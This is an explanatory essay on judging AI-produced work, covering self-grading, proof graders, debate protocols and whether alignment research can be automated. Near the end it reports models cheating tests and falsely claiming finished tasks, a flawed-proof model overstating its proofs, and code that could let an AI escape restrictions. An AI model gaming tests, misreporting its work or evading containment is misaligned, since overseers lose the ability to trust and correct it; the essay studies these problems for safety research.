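| Mendel Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

Most of these gains are substantial, but they don't always transfer to other benchmarks or models. HGM gained 27 points on Polyglot, but its scaffold didn't help on SWE-bench Pro. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

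The scaffold's code provides further evidence. A person can read a change and see that a tool for replacing one piece of text would help with almost any program, or that deleting the markers from a record helps with nothing. A change to a model's weights is much harder to judge.

However, every new setting in the table uses a test suite as the evaluator, as the original searches did. A scaffold that led an agent to write bloated code that passed the tests would score just as well in these settings. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, and these scores don't measure whether the improved agents do any better by that standard. Maintainers could find out by reviewing changes from the original and improved agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. They would have time to do this for a few finalists, but not for every agent in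 a search.

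## Can AI judges evaluate work that people cannot check directly?

When a search produces more work than people have time to review, something else has to judge it, and the most readily available judge is the model that did the work. Language models can sometimes judge an answer correctly even when they can't reliably produce a correct one, much as people often recognise a name that they couldn't recall.

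### When a model grades its own answers

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and then judges them itself, accepting 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 320 right ones and 300 wrong ones, so about 52% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 12 points without outside help. If it also accepted 80% of the wrong answers, there would be no gain.

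Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the *generation-verification gap*. It is the precision ceiling minus $p$, the share of all the answers that are right:

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}-p.$$

The gap is positive whenever the model accepts its right answers at a higher rate ($t$) than its wrong ones ($f$), so even a poor judge can help a little. But a model may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10.

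One study measured how much models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families gained from grading their own answers, with 128 answers to each question. In mathematics, larger models gained, but the smallest gained nothing, even though they got some answers right. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the share of the possible improvement they achieved rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train them. When one model graded another's answers, the gain was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to notice.

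The results for trivia questions and four-by-four Sudokus were less predictable. The table gives the accuracy of three Qwen-2 models and the points they gained by grading their own answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gain | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

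In complexity theory, Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. But a model still has to carry out the check, and only the largest of the three models could do this reliably. It nearly tripled its accuracy.

Newer measurements show that models can recognise some facts they cannot produce. The explanation Song and colleagues suggested for the trivia results, that a model either knows a fact or doesn't and so checking adds nothing, is therefore too simple. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the old ones but still recognised many of them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with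 real share prices and basketball scores. They could neither recognise nor produce the most obscure values, could only recognise some better-known ones, and could do both with the best known.

The two sets of results are compatible because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to reject wrong answers supplied by somebody else. In Song's experiments, the model judged its own wrong answers, which it already found plausible. Recognition also failed when Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

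Similar gaps appear in longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and leading models on command-line tasks. With repeated attempts, the small models closed much of the gap in finding solutions, but they were also worse at recognising when they had succeeded.

Repeated self-improvement soon stops producing gains. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, a loop that adds no new information, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large batch became less likely to contain a right one. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a more promising use of self-evaluation. Training models only to judge their own solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to produce solutions, and the models then used fewer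 words to reach an answer. But this training rewards correct judgements, so it requires knowing which solutions are right.

### Training a model to grade proofs

A proof written in ordinary language has no answer key, and a proof checker such as Lean can't verify it. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model may reach it by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train another model to write them.

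They started with 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the mathematicians gave a score of $s$ and the grader predicted $s'$, its reward was

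$$1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward gives full marks to a grader that scores a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score the grader's criticisms too, and trained a second checker to decide whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the second checker's score, so a correct grade supported by a made-up fault received no reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. These quality figures may overstate the improvement because they come from the second checker, whose scores the grader was trained to raise.

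The proof-writing model had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues made 76% of its reward depend on the proof and 24% on the honesty and quality of its self-assessment. A model that writes a hopeless proof and explains exactly why it fails receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

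As the proofs improved, their remaining flaws became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. People labelled these at first, but a procedure with three steps later replaced them:

1. Have the grader analyse the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, have several second checks vote on whether the fault is real.
3. Give the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or a score of 1 if no analysis finds a real fault. Discard unclear cases or send them to a mathematician.

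This procedure relies on Christiano's point that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. It supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every analysis misses the same flaw, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next grader learns to accept that flaw. Model judges often make the same mistakes, so adding analyses helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

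On the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the others, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, so a user would know not to rely on them.

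Far harder results have followed in 2026, many with Lean proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 is still relevant here because its evaluator worked without a formal language. But experts could grade competition proofs reliably, and the whole system was developed from their grades.

### Learning to check each step

A judge can also check a solution while it is being written. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a generator has a 50% chance of getting each next step right. It will complete a correct proof about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker examines each step as it is written, the generator can retry that step until it passes. It then needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 for the whole proof.

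In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a learned, imperfect checker can achieve much of this. Their system either gives a solution or answers "I don't know". The checker's false acceptance rate limits how often the solution is wrong, while false rejections mainly lead to more attempts and more "I don't know" answers. In the example above, a checker that rejects every wrong step but also half of the right ones doubles the average number of attempts to 80. With a checker that accepts every right step and 1% of wrong ones, the proof is faulty about 18% of the time, because a wrong step can be accepted at any of 20 points.

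Avoiding all false acceptances can make a checker very slow to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for what counts as a right step, and one of them is correct. A checker that follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. A checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule would reject it, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. Balcan and colleagues show that in this worst case, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

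Balcan and colleagues' checker also has to train on work that its own decisions have shaped. If it rejects a correct step, the generator may produce one it would never have produced under a perfect checker. A checker trained only on an expert's demonstrations won't have encountered these situations, and the researchers construct a case in which it accepts many more wrong steps because of this.

This theory explains how to apply an expert's judgement to far more work than the expert could review. The expert must still identify the first wrong step in practice solutions or supply all the right solutions to each practice problem. The theory also assumes that a right step always leads towards a solution, but in mathematics a step can be valid without helping to solve the problem.

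### True statements and worthwhile ones

Even a perfect test of truth would not show which true statements are worth having. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a long equation involving the golden ratio and the Gamma and zeta functions. A short program generated the equation and verified it instantly. The equation simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2, but a proof checker accepts it just as it would an important theorem.

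A mathematical result shows that a proof checker cannot identify which provable statements are valuable. Two people may agree about which statements are provable but have different lists of the valuable ones. A machine cannot use the checker to determine whose list is right, because the checker gives the same answers under either list. The machine can learn the difference only from examples of what people value, such as the theorems in published papers. With the checker, it can still output every provable statement and eventually include all the valuable ones without stating a falsehood, though it will bury them in trivia.

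Li, Han and colleagues also calculate how much trivia a machine must output to find valuable statements. In one family of problems, the literature records a share $\alpha$ of all the valuable statements, and the machine tries to find as many of them as it can. If it may output only a finite number of trivial statements, the best share it can guarantee is $\alpha/2$. With no limit, the share rises to $1-\alpha/2$. For a literature that records a fifth of what is valuable, these figures are 10% and 90%. To reach the higher share, the machine can make trivial statements very rare, for example about 1,000 of the first million outputs, but it can never stop producing them, because a machine that stays close to the published examples misses most of the rest.

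In the model, a definite list of valuable statements exists, but the machine can't see it. Real mathematicians disagree about which statements are valuable and change their minds, so their judgement is harder to learn than the list in the model.

### A dispute over a million steps

The judges described so far have had to find faults alone or with copies of themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to settle questions that would be too hard to answer without the debate.

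Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, run the same program for a million steps and report different results. The judge has no time to repeat the calculation, but can ask each of them what the computer's memory contained after step 500,000. If their answers differ, they diverged in the first half, and if the answers match, they diverged in the second. Either way, the judge now has a stretch of 500,000 steps with agreement at the start and disagreement at the end. The judge can keep halving the stretch in the same way, and after 20 halvings in total, only one step remains.

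At that point, Alice and Bob agree that the memory held the numbers 17 and 25 and that the next instruction was to add them. Alice says the result was 42 and Bob says 43. The judge does one addition and rules for Alice. A dispute about a billion steps would take only 30 halvings. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that any problem an efficient debate can settle can be settled by a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

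The example works because the judge can check a single step and because at least one of the two is honest and knows the memory's correct contents at every point. If both made the same mistake, they would have nothing to dispute. If they made different mistakes, the judge would catch one of them and might accept the other's wrong result.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One system submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function gives the wrong output for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its steps. The second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live software uses a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the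 rest of the change.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Narrowing a dispute step by step fails when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find where. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. He has to challenge one of the ranges, and he will probably pick one where Alice is right. She can then divide that range into ten smaller ones.

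Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. A judge who knew the quick test could settle the question about primes directly. The worrying cases are those where the debaters have good reason to distrust a conclusion but no such test to show the judge. Christiano's rule that flaws are easy to confirm once pointed out doesn't help if nobody can point them out.

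In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They keep dividing that part until they reach a piece small enough for the judge to check directly. If Alice was right about the direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was.

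Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent because one part is false and it could be any of the ten. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 90 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so a dishonest debater can no longer profit from a flaw that she can't locate either.

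The main theorem shows that Bob can always find suitable probabilities, and it puts an upper bound on how much more computing power he needs than Alice. The bound grows quickly with the number of parts in each round, $q$, because it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because one of its conditions was badly defined. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

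The condition they corrected, called *stability*, requires an argument that doesn't depend on every detail. An honest Alice needs such an argument because Bob's probabilities could also cast doubt on a true one. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority verdict. Some correct arguments have no stable version, and the method rejects them to avoid accepting false ones, just as Christiano refused programs he couldn't understand.

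In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method for the same class of problems. If Bob can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a part to challenge. Suppose the rule is to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those 66 must be wrong or fail to support it. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper chosen at random from the 66 has at least a one-in-four chance of being one of them, and 11 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

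If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The method rules out such arguments. It also lets the debate continue inside each paper. With 99 parts at each of five levels, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion final judgements. If every level is as stable as Alice's two-thirds majority, one random path has at least a 1 in $4^5$ (1,024) chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,000 random paths have a 95% chance of catching it.

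In this newer method, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and his guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can work with substantially fewer checks if it uses only people's verdicts. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach those verdicts.

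There is less evidence from practice. Li, Xun and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped some weak model judges assess other models' answers more accurately. They also regard DeepSeekMath-V2's training as similar to a debate, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. However, all of this theory treats the judge's verdict on the smallest pieces as the truth. A judge can easily meet that requirement when checking an addition, but it is much harder to judge correctly whether one paper supports another's conclusion.

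### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Some AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. People would then evaluate the results. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which sets out OpenAI's plans at the time, argues that this could work because evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, including research. Leike repeats the argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

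His examples range from problems in NP to sports, smartphones and ordinary jobs. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and employers would waste their money if assessing an employee took as long as doing the job. For research, he points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers.

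That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts, which he distinguishes from advancing knowledge. He also argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others.

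Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, dispute that human evaluation is good enough for this plan. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving, who proposed debate. They divide research tasks into "crisp" ones, such as proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people misjudge systematically, so that asking more people gives the same wrong answer.

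They give two main examples. Researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced system would behave well in every situation, so they measure proxies, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how well those proxies predict its behavior. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence into one overall estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, one that hides the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. The overall estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of about 500,000 even if each study had no other flaws.

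Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Systems that share training data may also make the same mistakes, including some that no human researcher would make. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for hidden plans. Current models already misreport some of their work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

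They don't think debate solves the problem yet. Dividing a safety assessment into parts still leaves questions that experts may disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to recombine parts whose errors are related. Dividing the work still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

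The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates three kinds: work that tries to improve a number, "normal science", and conceptual research. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about evaluating conceptual research, which people test mainly by thinking about it, though he expects automated experiments to help. Leike's argument applies well to the first two kinds. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies mostly to conceptual research and to the final judgement about safety, which draws on all three kinds.

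Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether debate or another form of AI help brings non-specialists' judgements closer to specialists' on questions that only specialists can answer reliably. They also suggest giving agents the notes from finished research projects that are too recent to be in the agents' training data, since the researchers already know how those projects turned out.

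### Outcomes that are unsafe to test

Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists thought carried light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm.

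Some questions don't allow this kind of correction, however clear the criteria are. Whether an AI system would misuse control of a power grid has a definite answer, and anyone could recognise the failure if it happened. But testing this directly means giving the system control, and a failed test would be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Running such an evaluator can cause harm even if it is easy to write, cheap to run and reliable. A search that tests 1,000 candidates, 1% of them dangerous, normally discards the ten bad ones and continues, but here testing those ten would cause ten disasters.

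Leike notes that a reviewer can't simply run a program to see what happens if it may contain code that lets an AI system escape its restrictions. He concedes that writing a new program might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the old one. He proposes making failures less harmful. A system that does alignment research doesn't need an internet connection, permission to run arbitrary code or much knowledge of biology, and people can discard any result they can't rigorously evaluate. He expects these limits to help for a while, but not to contain a very intelligent system that tries to escape.

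In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he is more hopeful and now thinks the problem as a whole increasingly looks solvable. He mentions that some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated on tests. Researchers could see these failures and work on them because the models were too weak to do much damage.

Bowkis and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact, because researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, where misbehaviour is often easy to spot. Someone then has to judge whether the methods will also work on a stronger system, and in the worst case, releasing that system is the first real test of the judgement.
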